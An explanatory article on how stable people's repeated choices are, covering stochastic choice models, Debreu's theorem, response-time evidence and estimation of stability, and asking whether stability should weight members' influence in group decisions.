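# Preference stability in repeated choices, and whether it should weight people's influence in group decisions

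## What is a stable preference, and why might it matter in a group decision?

Preference stability is the degree to which a person gives the same answer each time the same question comes up. People reverse a substantial fraction of their choices, whether minutes or days separate the trials, according to *Stochastic Choice Theory* (2025), an introduction to the mathematical models of such behaviour. Decision theory, the study of how people choose and how they ought to choose, has usually described a person by one fixed ranking of the options, but someone with a fixed ranking would have no reason to vary. Social choice theory, which studies how a group turns its members' preferences into one decision, mostly works with a single ranking or vote from each member. This doesn't distinguish a member who would always vote the same way from one who might have voted differently an hour later.

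A committee of five has to choose between two sites for a new library, A and B. Suppose each member could answer the question many times, under the same conditions and without remembering earlier answers. Three members would pick A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. The other two would pick B 95% of the time. If each member's usual answer counts as one vote, A wins by 3 to 2. Yet the three members in the majority choose almost at random, while the two who lose nearly always give the same answer. Should the committee take that difference into account?

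### The terms, with the committee's numbers

A person's choice probability, p, is the probability that they pick A over B when asked once under fixed conditions. It is 0.60 for each of the three members and 0.05 for each of the other two. A person's modal option is the one they pick more often, which is A for the three and B for the other two.

Response stability is the share of a person's repeated choices that go to the option they choose most often. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, measured it in a study of who should receive a donated kidney. They showed participants pairs of fictional patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks, and repeated some of the pairs in every session. They calculated stability separately for each repeated pair, so someone who chose the same patient in 8 of 10 showings was 80% stable on that pair. Stability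 cannot fall below 50%, because one of two options always gets at least half of the choices. Its counterpart in the model is the larger of p and 1−p, which is 60% for the three members and 95% for the two.

The stability margin, |2p−1|, expresses response stability on a scale that starts at 0. It is the share of choices that go to the modal option minus the share that go to the other, which is 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.2 for the three less steady members and 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 for the two steady ones. The choice of scale matters because the steady members are about 1.6 times as stable as the others by response stability, but 4.5 times as stable by the margin.

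| | Each of the three | Each of the two |
|---|---|---|
| Choice probability p (of picking A) | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Modal option | A | B |
| Response stability | 60% | 95% |
| Stability margin | 0.2 | 0.9 |

A utility function assigns a number to each option so that the option a person prefers gets the higher number. If we take each member's modal option as their preference, we can represent each of the three who prefer A with 2 for A and 1 for B, and each of the two who prefer B with 1 for A and 2 for B. But 10 for A and 1 for B would represent the three just as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) explains that a utility function in its simplest, ordinal form represents only the order of the options. It therefore doesn't capture the difference between choice probabilities of 60% and 95%. In a cardinal utility function, the size of the utility gap, which is the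 difference between the values of the two options, also has meaning. Whether a choice probability is evidence about that gap depends on the model of random choice that connects them.

A social choice function is a rule that takes the preferences of a group's members and returns the group's choice. In the formal version in *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (2009), the inputs are one ranking per member and the set of options on offer, and the output is some part of that set. For the committee the inputs are three rankings with A on top, two with B on top, and the set {A, B}. Majority rule, in the notation of Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, writes each vote for A as 1 and each vote for B as −1 and adds them up:

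1 + 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 1

The sum is positive, so the group chooses A. A weighted majority rule multiplies each vote by that member's voting weight before adding, and B wins if each of the two steady members has more than one and a half times the weight of each other member. A stability weight is a member's influence to the extent that it rises with their stability. A rule with such weights needs information that the standard function does not use, because five rankings don't show how often anyone would depart from them.

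### One fixed ranking, or a set of probabilities

Textbook choice theory assumes that a person's preferences are complete and transitive. Completeness means that for any two options, the person either prefers one or is indifferent. Transitivity means that if the person finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, they also find A at least as good as C. Such a person picks the best option available, so someone who prefers A to B always chooses A (p = 1), and someone who prefers B never does (p = 0). Choices can vary only when the person is indifferent, and the theory does not predict how often they will then choose each option. This description does not easily fit a group member who leans towards A and picks it 60% of the time.

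The alternative is to describe a person by a stochastic (random) choice function, which assigns a probability between 0 and 1 to every option in every set of options. With two options, the single number p is enough. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) gives two interpretations of these probabilities. The person's behaviour may itself be probabilistic, or it may follow fixed rules that depend on circumstances the observer only partly knows. For example, a committee member might pick site A whenever she has come by bicycle and site B otherwise. If she cycles on 60% of days, a colleague who doesn't know about the bicycle will only see that she picks A 60% of the time.

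Lu and Saito's *A repeated-choice foundation for stochastic choice* gives conditions under which choice probabilities are the long-run frequencies of one person's best choices. The person's tastes shift over time, she knows they will keep shifting, and each choice is optimal when she makes it. In this model, someone can have a response stability of 60% without making any mistakes.

Counting only each member's most frequent choice treats people whose choices vary as if they always chose the same option. This misstates one in twenty answers from the two steady members and two in five from the other three.

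Nobody can tell the two kinds of person apart by asking once. If 600 people in a poll of 1,000 pick A, it could be that those 600 would always pick A and the other 400 would always pick B, or that all 1,000 have p = 0.60. The expected totals are the same in both cases. If the pollster asks again, nobody in the first population changes sides, but about 480 people in the second do (2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48). *Stochastic Potential Choices and Outcomes* (2026) gives a general version of this point, which assumes that each person's probabilities stay the same between askings, earlier choices do not influence later ones, and the chance element in one answer is independent of that in the next. Even under these assumptions, repeated choices can show only that someone varies in a way that fits a constant p, not that the variation is fundamentally random, because any finite series of answers could also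 have been fixed beforehand.

The kidney study contains a real example of the ambiguity in the poll. For one pair of patients in their second experiment, Boerstler and colleagues found that 52.9% of all responses favoured the first patient, but that average response stability was 86.4%. Stability would have been far lower if every participant had p close to one half. Most of the near-even split must therefore have come from participants disagreeing with one another, and only a smaller part from participants changing their own answers.

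### Wavering, change over time, and cycles

"Stable" has other meanings in the study of preferences, and two are easy to confuse with giving the same answer when asked again.

Response stability is different from keeping an attitude over years. A person may favour A throughout her thirties and B throughout her fifties, without hesitating in either period. Such changes can come from new beliefs, values or tastes, and they have their own literature. In *Preference Change*, Strohmaier and Messerli discuss whether decision theory can accommodate them and how people should choose now if their preferences might be different later. Response stability alone does not distinguish a change of mind from wavering. For example, if one person answers ABABBABAAB over ten trials and another answers AAAAABBBBB, both have a response stability of 50%. A constant probability p of one half of choosing A would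 describe the first person well. The second has more likely changed her mind, with p moving from near 1 to near 0, so it would be a mistake to call her undecided.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, tried to distinguish considered changes of view from effects such as tiredness, because designers who train an AI system on people's moral judgements would want it to follow the former and ignore the latter. They gave more than 400 people kidney allocation questions in three to five sessions. Participants changed their answers to the repeated questions around 6–20% of the time on average. The researchers also fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers in each session, and found that the models' predictions agreed less as the time between sessions grew. So some of the change looks like drift, even within two weeks. The later models drew on fewer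 features of the patients for some participants, but the researchers saw little beyond random fluctuation in others.

The other use concerns whether a person's preferences fit together. Preferences are cyclic if somebody prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences gives the example of a stamp collector who has such preferences among three stamps and will pay 10 cents for each exchange that she likes. She starts with stamp A, trades it for C, trades C for B, and trades B for A, so she has paid 30 cents to end up with the stamp she started with. She could still answer each of the three pairwise questions the same way every time, which would give her a response stability of 100% on all of them. A person can also waver on every pair and still have modal options that form a ranking without cycles. Cycles cannot arise when there are only two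 options, as in the committee.

### What a claim to influence would have to rest on

When members' preferences shift, the committee's decisions can shift too, which is a practical reason to care about stability even if it shouldn't affect members' influence. In *Majority voting with stochastic preferences*, Méon (2006) studied committees whose members' preferences shift partly because of shocks to individual members and partly because of shocks common to all. Majority voting dampens the individual shocks but not the common ones, and the resulting policy is less volatile than one a single member would have chosen. A group that only wants predictable decisions can therefore make them somewhat more predictable through ordinary majority voting, especially if the group is large. This does not settle whose wishes should prevail when the members with stable preferences want B and the others lean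 towards A.

Settling that requires knowing what the probabilities measure. A member who picks A 60% of the time may prefer it slightly. She may be unable to tell the sites apart on the points she cares about, as a coffee drinker cannot taste one extra grain of sugar. She may be indifferent, in which case, as Boerstler and colleagues point out, she can choose differently on different days without changing how she decides. Or she may have been distracted, or have no settled view. How to read the number also depends on what a preference is, which philosophers dispute. Some hold that preferences only summarise patterns of choice, so the 60% describes her preference itself. Others hold that preferences are mental states behind choices, so unsteady answers could conceal a steady preference. Boerstler and colleagues imagine a doctor who one day wants medical resources spread equally across hospitals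 and the next day wants them sent where they will treat the most patients, though nothing relevant has changed. They conclude that we would not know which policy the doctor "really prefers, if either".

Whatever the probabilities measure, it is a separate question whether it gives anyone a claim to influence. Even if p tracked the strength of a preference exactly, someone could still hold that each member should have one vote, however strongly they feel.

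People can argue for giving stable members more weight on three grounds. The first is strength of preference. They can argue that the two steady members probably care more about getting B than the other three care about getting A, and that a group should give stronger preferences more weight. The second is reliability, which applies where the question has a right answer, such as which site is less likely to flood. Here they can argue that a member whose judgement stays the same is more likely to have judged correctly. The third is genuineness. They can argue that an answer that could easily have gone the other way may express a passing mood, and that only real preferences should influence the group's decision.

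There are two main objections to giving people with stable preferences more influence. The equality objection is that unequal weights violate anonymity, the condition that the result should depend on which votes people cast and not on who casts them. The manipulation objection is that members who learn that stability earns influence can give the same answer every time, whatever they think of the options.

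## How do models of random choice connect preference to choice probability?

Suppose a member of the library committee picks site A 60% of the time. To infer what she prefers, we need a model of why her answers vary. She might have a constant preference that chance disturbances sometimes outweigh. She might sometimes answer carelessly, or prefer different sites in different states of mind. Economists have a model for each of these possibilities. Strzalecki's *Stochastic Choice Theory* surveys the models commonly used in behavioural economics and in econometrics, the statistical analysis of economic data.

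### Adding a disturbance to the utility gap

Suppose a member's utility function gives site A the value 5 and site B the value 4, so the utility gap is 1. If nothing else affected her choice, she would always pick A. The standard model adds a random disturbance to the gap each time she chooses, and she picks A whenever the sum is positive. A disturbance of −0.3 makes the sum 0.7, so she picks A, while a disturbance of −1.6 makes it −0.6, so she picks B. Her choice probability for A is the probability that the sum is positive.

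How often this happens depends on the size of the gap relative to the usual size of the disturbances, which is the noise scale, σ. The model is therefore

p = F(utility gap / σ)

where F is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and turns any number into a probability. If the disturbances are as likely to favour A as B, F(0) is one half, so a person with no utility gap picks each option half the time. As the gap in favour of A grows, or as σ shrinks, p approaches 1. Economists call models of this form Fechnerian, after Gustav Fechner, who studied the measurement of sensation in the nineteenth century.

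F usually takes one of two forms. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed that the impression each option makes varies from one occasion to the next, following a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. The difference between two impressions is then also normal, so F is the cumulative normal curve.

R. Duncan Luce took another route in *Individual Choice Behavior* (1959). He assumed that the odds of choosing one option rather than another do not depend on what else is on offer. If no option has a probability of zero, it follows that each option has a positive weight, v, and that

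p = v(A) / (v(A) + v(B))

The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry had already used this formula for comparisons between pairs in 1952. It also describes drawing a marble from a bag: with three blue marbles and one green, the probability of drawing blue is 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75. To bring in utilities, let each option's weight be e raised to the power of its utility divided by σ. The formula then becomes the logistic curve:

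p = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap/σ))

In this version the log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), equal the utility gap divided by σ. The log-odds are ln(0.60/0.40) = 0.41 for each of the three committee members who lean towards A, and ln(0.05/0.95) = −2.94 for each of the two who nearly always pick B. Relative to the noise, the steady members' gap is therefore about 7.3 times as large as the others'. With the normal curve the ratio is about 6.5, and the ratio of their stability margins was only 4.5. After rescaling, the two curves never differ by more than about one percentage point, so they are hard to tell apart in practice. But a rule that weighted people by their measured gaps would give different results depending on which curve its designers chose.

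The main prediction of either version is that p rises with the gap. Experiments on perception very strongly support the equivalent claim that people pick the brighter of two lights more often when the difference in brightness is larger. The prediction is harder to test for preferences because nobody can measure a utility gap directly. Mosteller and Nogee (1951) let people accept or decline bets, and assumed that a person was indifferent to a bet they accepted about half the time. They used those bets to estimate each person's utility for certain sums of money, and joined the points with straight lines to cover the sums in between. They could then test the prediction on the remaining choices. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) recount in *Time Will Tell* that people did not always choose the option with the higher estimated utility, but chose it more often when its advantage was larger.

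### Large gap or low noise?

In the logistic model, the choice probability p depends only on the ratio of the utility gap to the noise scale σ. A gap of 2 with a noise scale of 1 gives p = 1/(1 + e^(−2)) = 0.88, as does a gap of 1 with a noise scale of 0.5 or a gap of 20 with a noise scale of 10. Asking the question more often gives a better estimate of p, but it will never show whether the person has a strong preference and noisy choices or a weak preference and precise ones.

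Adding options helps with part of the problem. Suppose the committee also considers a third site, C, and two members, Ana and Ben, choose repeatedly between each pair of sites.

| Choice | Ana's p | Ana's log-odds | Ben's p | Ben's log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.73 | 1 | 0.88 | 2 |
| B over C | 0.88 | 2 | 0.98 | 4 |
| A over C | 0.95 | 3 | 0.998 | 6 |

If Ana's noise scale is the same for every pair, her utility gap between B and C is twice her gap between A and B, which we could not have learned from a single pair. We can also use the last row to test the model. The gap between A and C must equal the sum of the other two gaps, so the model predicts log-odds of 3, or p = 0.95. If Ana picked A over C only 80% of the time, the logistic model with constant noise would be wrong about her.

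Ben's log-odds are twice Ana's for every pair. His utility gaps may be twice as large as hers with the same noise, or the same size as hers with half the noise. Observing choices between more pairs can't show which description is right, because multiplying all of a person's utilities and their σ by the same number leaves every choice probability unchanged.

To compare σ between people, we need an assumption about what they have in common. If everyone has the same noise scale, Ben has the larger gaps. If instead the distance between the best and the worst site is the same for everyone, Ben is the more sensitive chooser and cares no more than Ana does. If the sites also differed in how much each member would have to pay, we could express each person's gaps and noise in pounds, but we would still have to assume that a pound is worth the same to both to compare Ana with Ben.

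Comparing one person with herself is easier. If Ana's log-odds are 1, 2 and 3 when she is rested and 0.5, 1 and 1.5 when she is tired, the natural explanation is that tiredness has doubled her noise scale. This explanation still assumes that tiredness doesn't halve all her utility gaps.

Even within one person, σ may differ between pairs, and our assumptions about this can change our conclusions. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues cite a study of risky choices by Buschena and Zilberman (2000) that tested expected utility theory, which says that people value a gamble by the average utility of its outcomes. The data favoured rival theories when the researchers assumed the same noise for every choice, but when they analysed the same choices and let the noise vary, no rival improved on expected utility.

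### From probabilities to a scale of differences

Using the logistic curve means assuming the shape of F in advance. Gérard Debreu found a way to avoid this in *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility* (1958). He asked which patterns of choice probabilities could come from some utility function and some rising curve, whatever its shape. Write p(a, b) for the probability of picking a over b. The central requirement is the quadruple condition, which applies to any four options a, b, c and d:

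p(a, b) ≥ p(c, d) exactly when p(a, c) ≥ p(b, d)

If p rises with the utility gap, the first inequality means that u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d). Adding u(b) to both sides and subtracting u(c) gives u(a) − u(c) ≥ u(b) − u(d), which is the second inequality. Anyone whose choices fit a Fechnerian model must therefore satisfy the condition.

Debreu's theorem is the converse, which is harder to prove. If the condition holds and the set of options is rich enough, there is a utility function for which a larger difference in utility always goes with a larger p. Rich enough means that the set has no holes. For example, if a person picks b over a 60% of the time and c over a 90% of the time, then for any percentage in between, the set must contain an option that she picks over a at exactly that rate.

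With such a set we could build the scale one step at a time. We would start with some option x₀ and find an option x₁ that the person picks over it 75% of the time, then an x₂ that she picks over x₁ equally often, and an x₃ that she picks over x₂ equally often. Each step is one just noticeable difference, the smallest gap that she detects with that probability, and it counts as one unit of utility. The quadruple condition ensures that the steps are consistent. For example, it implies that she picks x₂ over x₀ exactly as often as x₃ over x₁, since both pairs are two steps apart. An option that she picks over x₀ between 50% and 75% of the time falls within the first step, and smaller steps would locate it more precisely.

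The resulting utility function is cardinal, so we can meaningfully say that one gap is twice another. The zero point and the unit remain arbitrary, as they are for temperature in degrees Celsius. Debreu's theorem therefore doesn't help us compare Ana with Ben, since each has a scale with its own unit. A real committee also has only a few sites to choose from. With so few options, several utility functions that differ in the relative sizes of the gaps can fit the same probabilities, even if we know those probabilities exactly.

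### Three or more options

Probabilistic versions of transitivity are weaker conditions than Debreu's. They are useful when we doubt that probabilities measure utility gaps but still want to know whether someone's choices amount to a ranking. Suppose a person picks A over B and B over C, each at least half the time.

- Weak stochastic transitivity requires that she also pick A over C at least half the time.
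- Strong stochastic transitivity requires that she pick A over C at least as often as the larger of the other two probabilities.

If she picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, the weak condition requires p(A, C) to be at least 0.50, and the strong condition requires at least 0.80. The logistic model allows only one value. It multiplies the two odds, (7/3) × 4 = 9.33, which gives p(A, C) = 0.90. A result of 0.75 would satisfy the weak condition but violate the strong one. A result of 0.40 would violate both, and her modal options would form a cycle. If the weak condition holds for every set of three options and no pair is evenly split, her modal options form a ranking.

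Every Fechnerian model satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, but reasonable choices can violate it. Suppose a member can't decide between sites A and B, so she picks each half the time (p = 0.50). If she is then offered A+, which is site A with a free bicycle rack, she will pick it over A almost every time because it is plainly better. But she may pick A+ over B only 52% of the time, because the rack matters little compared with the other differences between the two sites. The strong condition would require a figure close to 100%.

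In this example, p is much higher for A+ against A than for A+ against B, although the rack makes only a small difference to her utility. She is certain because the comparison is easy. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues let the noise differ freely from pair to pair so that their model can accommodate such comparisons. If the committee measured stability using options that are easy to compare, it could mistake an easy comparison for a strong preference.

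### Random slips

In the tremble model, a person has a fixed preference but sometimes fails to act on it. She may have pressed the wrong button or not read the question. In a fixed share of her choices she picks at random, with equal chances for each option, and in the rest she picks the one she prefers. If she prefers A and 20% of her choices are random, she picks A in the other 80% and in half of the random ones:

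p = 0.80 + 0.10 = 0.90

This calculation does not include the utility gap, so she would pick A 90% of the time whether she thought it slightly better than B or desperately wanted it.

Under this model, the stability margin, |2p − 1|, equals the share of choices that are not random, which is 0.80 in this case. The three members with p = 0.60 have a margin of 0.2, so they must be choosing at random 80% of the time. The two steady members have a margin of 0.9, so they choose at random 10% of the time. If the model is right, a committee that gave more weight to stable members would be rewarding them for paying attention.

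The tremble model predicts that a person is equally stable on every question where she is not indifferent, as long as her rate of slips stays the same. This conflicts with the pattern that Mosteller and Nogee found, so trembles are unlikely to explain all variation in choice, though they could explain some of it. We can combine the models by letting a person follow the logistic curve in most choices and pick at random in the rest. If 20% of her choices are random, her choice probability cannot exceed 0.90, even when the utility gap is enormous. An analyst who overlooked the slips would convert 0.90 to log-odds of 2.2 and report a moderate gap.

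The tremble model also shows that Debreu's condition demands more than transitivity. Someone who ranks A above B and B above C, but chooses at random 20% of the time, picks the higher-ranked option with probability 0.90 in all three pairs. This satisfies strong stochastic transitivity. But if p measured the gap in preference, the gap between A and C would equal the gap between A and B. B and C would then have no gap between them, and she would pick B over C only half the time. Her choices come from a consistent ranking, but we can't recover a scale of differences from them.

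### Different states of mind

In the random preference model, a person ranks the options differently in different states of mind, and always chooses the one she ranks highest at the time. Her p is the share of states in which she prefers A. The committee member who prefers A on days when she cycles fits this model, as do the people with shifting tastes in Lu and Saito's account.

If p = 0.7, she may be nearly indifferent on every occasion, or she may have a strong preference on every occasion, with A far better in 70% of states and B far better in 30%. Her response stability is 70% either way. In the second case, she may look half-hearted over ten sessions, yet be bitterly disappointed whenever she doesn't get the site she wants that day.

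The model also permits cycles that no Fechnerian model allows. Suppose a member is equally often in each of three moods:

- Cautious: A, then B, then C.
- Sociable: B, then C, then A.
- Thrifty: C, then A, then B.

She prefers A to B in the cautious and thrifty moods, so p(A, B) = 2/3. By the same count, p(B, C) and p(C, A) are also 2/3. The options she picks more often in each pair therefore form a cycle, which violates weak stochastic transitivity even though her ranking is consistent within each mood. Majority voting can produce the same kind of cycle in a group, and in this model one person's choices over time resemble a group's votes.

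The random preference model rules out some patterns of choice. No ranking can put A above B, B above C and C above A, so at most two of these three preferences can hold in any mood. The probabilities of the three corresponding choices therefore cannot add up to more than 2. If somebody picked A over B, B over C and C over A 80% of the time each, the total would be 2.4, and no mixture of rankings could produce her choices. Even when somebody's choices fit the model, we may not be able to work out her moods from them. With four options, for example, the choice probabilities may not show whether the moods in which she prefers A to B are also those in which she prefers C to D.

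The models give different accounts of the three members who pick A 60% of the time.

| Model | What p = 0.60 means | What would raise p to 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | The gap favours A and is 0.41 times the noise scale | A gap about seven times as large, or about one seventh of the noise |
| Tremble | She prefers A but chooses at random 80% of the time | Choosing at random only 10% of the time |
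| Random preference | A is better in 60% of her states of mind | A being better in 95% of them |

### When the more frequent choice is not the preferred one

In the logistic and tremble models, a person who picks A more than half the time prefers A overall. This inference can fail when preferences shift between states. Suppose A is better by 1 unit of utility on seven days out of ten, and B is better by 10 units on the other three. She picks A 70% of the time, but A's average utility advantage is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 10 = −2.3, so B is better for her on average.

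Alós-Ferrer and colleagues point out that, without assumptions about how the random part of utility behaves, we cannot infer from choice probabilities which option has the higher average utility. They describe this result as well known to specialists but rarely stated. If the probability of choosing A is 0.60, the utility gap favours A on 60% of occasions, but we don't know how large the gap is on those occasions or on the others. If the random part is symmetric, so that a disturbance towards A is as likely as one of the same size towards B, a probability above one half for A does imply that the average gap favours A. Analysts who use the normal or logistic curve make this assumption, because both curves are symmetric.

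Asymmetric noise can arise from an ordinary model of attitudes to risk. In an example from Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, a person chooses between a certain payment of 1 and a gamble that pays 20 with probability 1/20 and otherwise nothing. Her utility for a sum of money is that sum raised to the power α, where a lower α means she dislikes risk more. On each occasion, α is equally likely to take any value between 0.4 and 1.4. She takes the gamble when α is above 1, which is 40% of the time, and the safe payment the other 60%. But the gamble's utility can exceed the safe payment's by as much as 2.31, while the safe payment's never exceeds the gamble's by more than 0.83. Because she chooses the safe payment more often, an analyst who assumed symmetric noise would conclude that she prefers it, even though the gamble's utility is higher by about 0.05 on average.

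This conclusion depends on how we compare utilities across her moods. The example gives the payment of 1 a utility of 1 for every value of α. If we instead fixed the utility of 20 at 1 for every α, she would make the same choices, but the average gap would be about 0.05 in favour of the safe payment. We cannot determine from choices alone which scale is right, just as we cannot determine from them whether Ben's gaps are larger than Ana's. To say which option somebody prefers on average, we also need evidence of how strong her preferences are on different occasions.

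### Response times

The time a person takes to answer may provide that evidence, because people usually decide faster when the options are further apart. They are quicker to say which of two numbers is larger when the numbers differ by more, and researchers have found the same pattern in choices between colours, between gambles, and between sooner and later payments. This is slightly odd from an economic point of view, because people spend the most time on the decisions that matter least to them. A likely explanation is that small differences in value take longer to detect.

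Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) show that response times can replace assumptions about the shape of the noise. They assume that people answer faster when the utility gap on a given occasion is larger, in either direction, but they don't need a formula for how speed depends on the gap. A quick choice of B then suggests that B's utility was much higher at that moment, and a slow choice suggests that it was only slightly higher.

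Under their criterion, the data reveal a preference for A over B if A has been chosen more often than B within every possible time limit. Suppose a member makes 100 choices, 60 for A and 40 for B. Within two seconds she has picked A 30 times and B 10 times, within four seconds the totals are 50 and 25, and A also leads at every other limit. Then A has the higher average utility. If she had instead picked B 25 times and A only 5 times within the first two seconds, the criterion would not apply, because those fast choices of B could come from occasions when B was much better.

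Each time limit corresponds to a size of utility gap, because only gaps above that size produce answers within the limit. If A leads at every limit, then gaps above any given size favour A at least as often as B, so the average gap cannot favour B.

In symbols, let F_A(t) be the share of her A choices that she makes within time t, and F_B(t) the same share for B. The condition for a preference for A is

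F_B(t) ≤ (p / (1 − p)) × F_A(t) for every t

For a person with p = 0.50, the multiplier is 1, so her choices of B must be slower than her choices of A across the whole range of response times. The multiplier rises to 1.5 at p = 0.60 and to 19 at p = 0.95. The more stable her choices are, the faster her rare choices of the other option can be without casting doubt on her preference for the usual one.

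The criterion would not settle the case of the gamble, because neither option leads at every time limit. Gaps above 0.83 only favour the gamble, so the fastest fifth of the choices would all be for it, but the safe payment would be chosen more often overall. The analyst would learn less than by assuming symmetric noise, but would avoid drawing a conclusion that the data do not support.

If we assume symmetric noise, response times can also reveal a preference between two options that the person has never compared, as Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show. If she picks C over A slowly and C over B quickly, C is probably only slightly better than A and much better than B, so she prefers A to B. Because response times vary from one choice to the next, we compare them at a percentile that depends on how often she picks C. If she picks C over A 80% of the time, we take the time within which she makes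 the fastest 0.20/0.80 = 25% of her choices of C. With symmetric noise, a gap of more than twice the average is as likely as a gap on the wrong side of zero, which here has a 20% chance. These large gaps account for a quarter of the 80% of choices that go to C, so the 25th percentile is the time she takes when the gap is twice its average. A shorter time at that percentile means a larger average gap. If the noise also has the same shape and size for every pair, we can calculate how often she would pick A over B from her choices and response times for C against A and C against B.

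The criterion for the unrestricted case is cautious but still useful. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that it recovers every preference when the data come from any model with symmetric noise in which larger utility gaps lead to faster answers. It also works for drift-diffusion models, which psychologists use to describe a person who gathers evidence for each option until one is far enough ahead. It still works when response times vary randomly, as long as the variation is independent of the choice and does not reverse the usual link between speed and utility gap.

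Slips and impulses are more of a problem. If a member hits the wrong button in half a second, the criterion would treat that very fast choice of B as a moment of strong preference. We also can't compare two people's noise scales from response times alone. Ben may answer faster than Ana because his utility gaps are larger, or because he reads faster. To tell which, we would have to assume that they both take the same time to answer when their utility gaps are the same size.

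## How can stability be estimated from repeated choices?

We can't observe a choice probability p directly, so we have to estimate it, along with a measure of stability, from the answers a member of the library committee gives. With few answers the estimates are imprecise, and some of the obvious measures of stability are also too high on average.

### Why each person must answer more than once

As with the poll of 1,000 people, a pooled 60% for site A fits a group in which everyone has p = 0.60, one in which 60% of the members always pick A, and many mixtures in between. The pooled share estimates the mean of the members' choice probabilities, m, but it doesn't show how widely they spread around that mean. If V is the variance of p across the group, the average self-agreement rate is

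m² + (1 − m)² + 2V

With m = 0.60, the expected share of members who repeat their first answer is 0.52 if everyone has the same p (V = 0) and 1 if nobody ever varies (V = 0.24). Asking the whole group twice is enough to estimate V. For example, if 76% of members repeat their first answer, V is about 0.12. But weighting people by stability requires identifying the stable members, which takes many answers from each person.

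Pooling can also make a group whose members all satisfy one theory of choice appear to satisfy a competing theory, as Chen, Regenwetter and Davis-Stober (2021) warn in *Collective Choice May Tell Nothing About Anyone's Individual Preferences*. Larger samples and better data do not help, because the error comes from the pooling itself. Suppose half of a group has p = 0.95 and the other half has p = 0.25. The pooled share is 0.60 and its log-odds are 0.41, which suggests a mild leaning towards A that no member has.

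In research on attitudes to risk, economists can ask people to choose between a safe payment and a gamble, or ask what sum would be worth as much to them as the gamble. More people usually favour the safe payment when they choose than when they state a value, and many researchers concluded that the two answers don't reflect one constant preference. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) shows that the overall shares favouring the safe payment can differ even if everyone's preferences are constant, because one method may be noisier than the other. Suppose 60 people in 100 prefer the safe payment, and everyone follows their preference 90% of the time when choosing but only 60% of the time when stating a value. The safe payment then wins 58% of the choices and 52% of the valuations.

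If the noise can also vary from person to person, the two pooled shares can differ by up to 50 percentage points without any change of preference. A single person's two probabilities are more constrained, because they must lie on the same side of one half as long as the noise is symmetric. O'Donoghue and colleagues checked 323 earlier experiments against these limits, and even under their strictest assumptions they could statistically rule out constant preferences in only 20% of them. For 84 sets of data in which the same people had answered both kinds of question, they linked each person's answers, assumed normal distributions, and rejected constant preferences in roughly 80%. The individual data made the test much more sensitive, although a rejection could also mean that the distributions are not normal.

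### Eight answers out of ten

Suppose Clara, another committee member, answers the same question ten times and picks A eight times. We assume for now that her p stays constant and that no answer influences another.

| Measure | Calculation | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Choice probability | 8/10 | 0.80 |
| Response stability | larger of 8/10 and 2/10 | 0.80 |
| Stability margin | (8 − 2)/10 | 0.60 |
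| Log-odds | ln(8/2) | 1.39 |
| Self-agreement rate | (8×7 + 2×1)/(10×9) | 0.64 |

The self-agreement rate needs some explanation. Putting 0.80 into p² + (1−p)² gives 0.68, which is too high on average because it in effect compares each answer with itself as well as with the others. The correct estimate counts only pairs of different answers. If a person picks A k times in n, it is

[k(k−1) + (n−k)(n−k−1)] / [n(n−1)]

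Clara's ten answers form 45 pairs. Both answers are A in 28 of them and both are B in one, so 29 of the 45 pairs agree, or 64%.

These figures are all rough. A 95% interval for p, calculated by the standard Wilson method, runs from 0.49 to 0.94. This includes 0.5, so we can't quite rule out that Clara has no preference. About one in nine people who decided by tossing a coin would split their ten answers 8 to 2 or more unevenly.

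More answers narrow the interval slowly. If Clara picked A 40 times in 50, it would run from 0.67 to 0.89, and with 80 in 100 it would run from 0.71 to 0.87. To estimate a p of about 0.80 to within ten percentage points either way, we need about 60 answers, and to within five points we need about 250. Comparing two people can take more answers than any committee member will give to a question about library sites. If one has p = 0.80 and the other has p = 0.90, we need about 200 answers from each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a conventional test.

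### Why people look more stable than they are

Response stability is also biased upwards. The modal option is whichever one the person happened to pick more often, so a chance imbalance in either direction makes her look more stable. If someone with p = 0.50 answers twice, half the time her answers match and she scores 100%, and half the time they differ and she scores 50%, so her expected score is 75%. With ten answers her expected score is 62%, and with only one answer her score is always 100%.

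| True p | Expected score, 2 answers | 4 answers | 10 answers | 50 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 75% | 69% | 62% | 56% |
| 0.60 | 76% | 70% | 65% | 60% |
| 0.80 | 84% | 81% | 80% | 80% |
| 0.95 | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |

The bias is largest for the people who waver most, so it makes members look more alike than they are. The three committee members with p = 0.60 and the two who pick B 95% of the time differ by 35 percentage points in true response stability. If each answered twice, the expected difference between their measured scores would be only 19 points. The stability margin has twice the bias. Its true value is 0 for someone with p = 0.50, but after ten answers we should expect to measure about 0.25. People with the same p can also get different scores by chance, and a weighting rule would turn those differences into unequal influence.

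The self-agreement estimate in the table of Clara's results avoids the bias but sometimes gives impossible values. Someone who splits ten answers evenly gets 0.44, although no true self-agreement rate can be below 0.50. We have to leave such values unchanged for averages to be right, because rounding them up to 0.50 would bring the bias back. We can also use the estimate to calculate the margin in another way, because the margin squared is 1 less than twice the self-agreement rate. For Clara this gives a margin of 0.54 instead of 0.60.

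Another possibility is to find the option a person chose most often in one half of the answers and count how often they choose it in the other half. For someone with p = 0.50, the expected result is then exactly 50%. But this method underestimates stability for people with weak leanings, because the first half will sometimes point to the wrong option. If a person with p = 0.60 gives five answers in each half, the expected result is 54% rather than 60%.

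### Using what we know about other people

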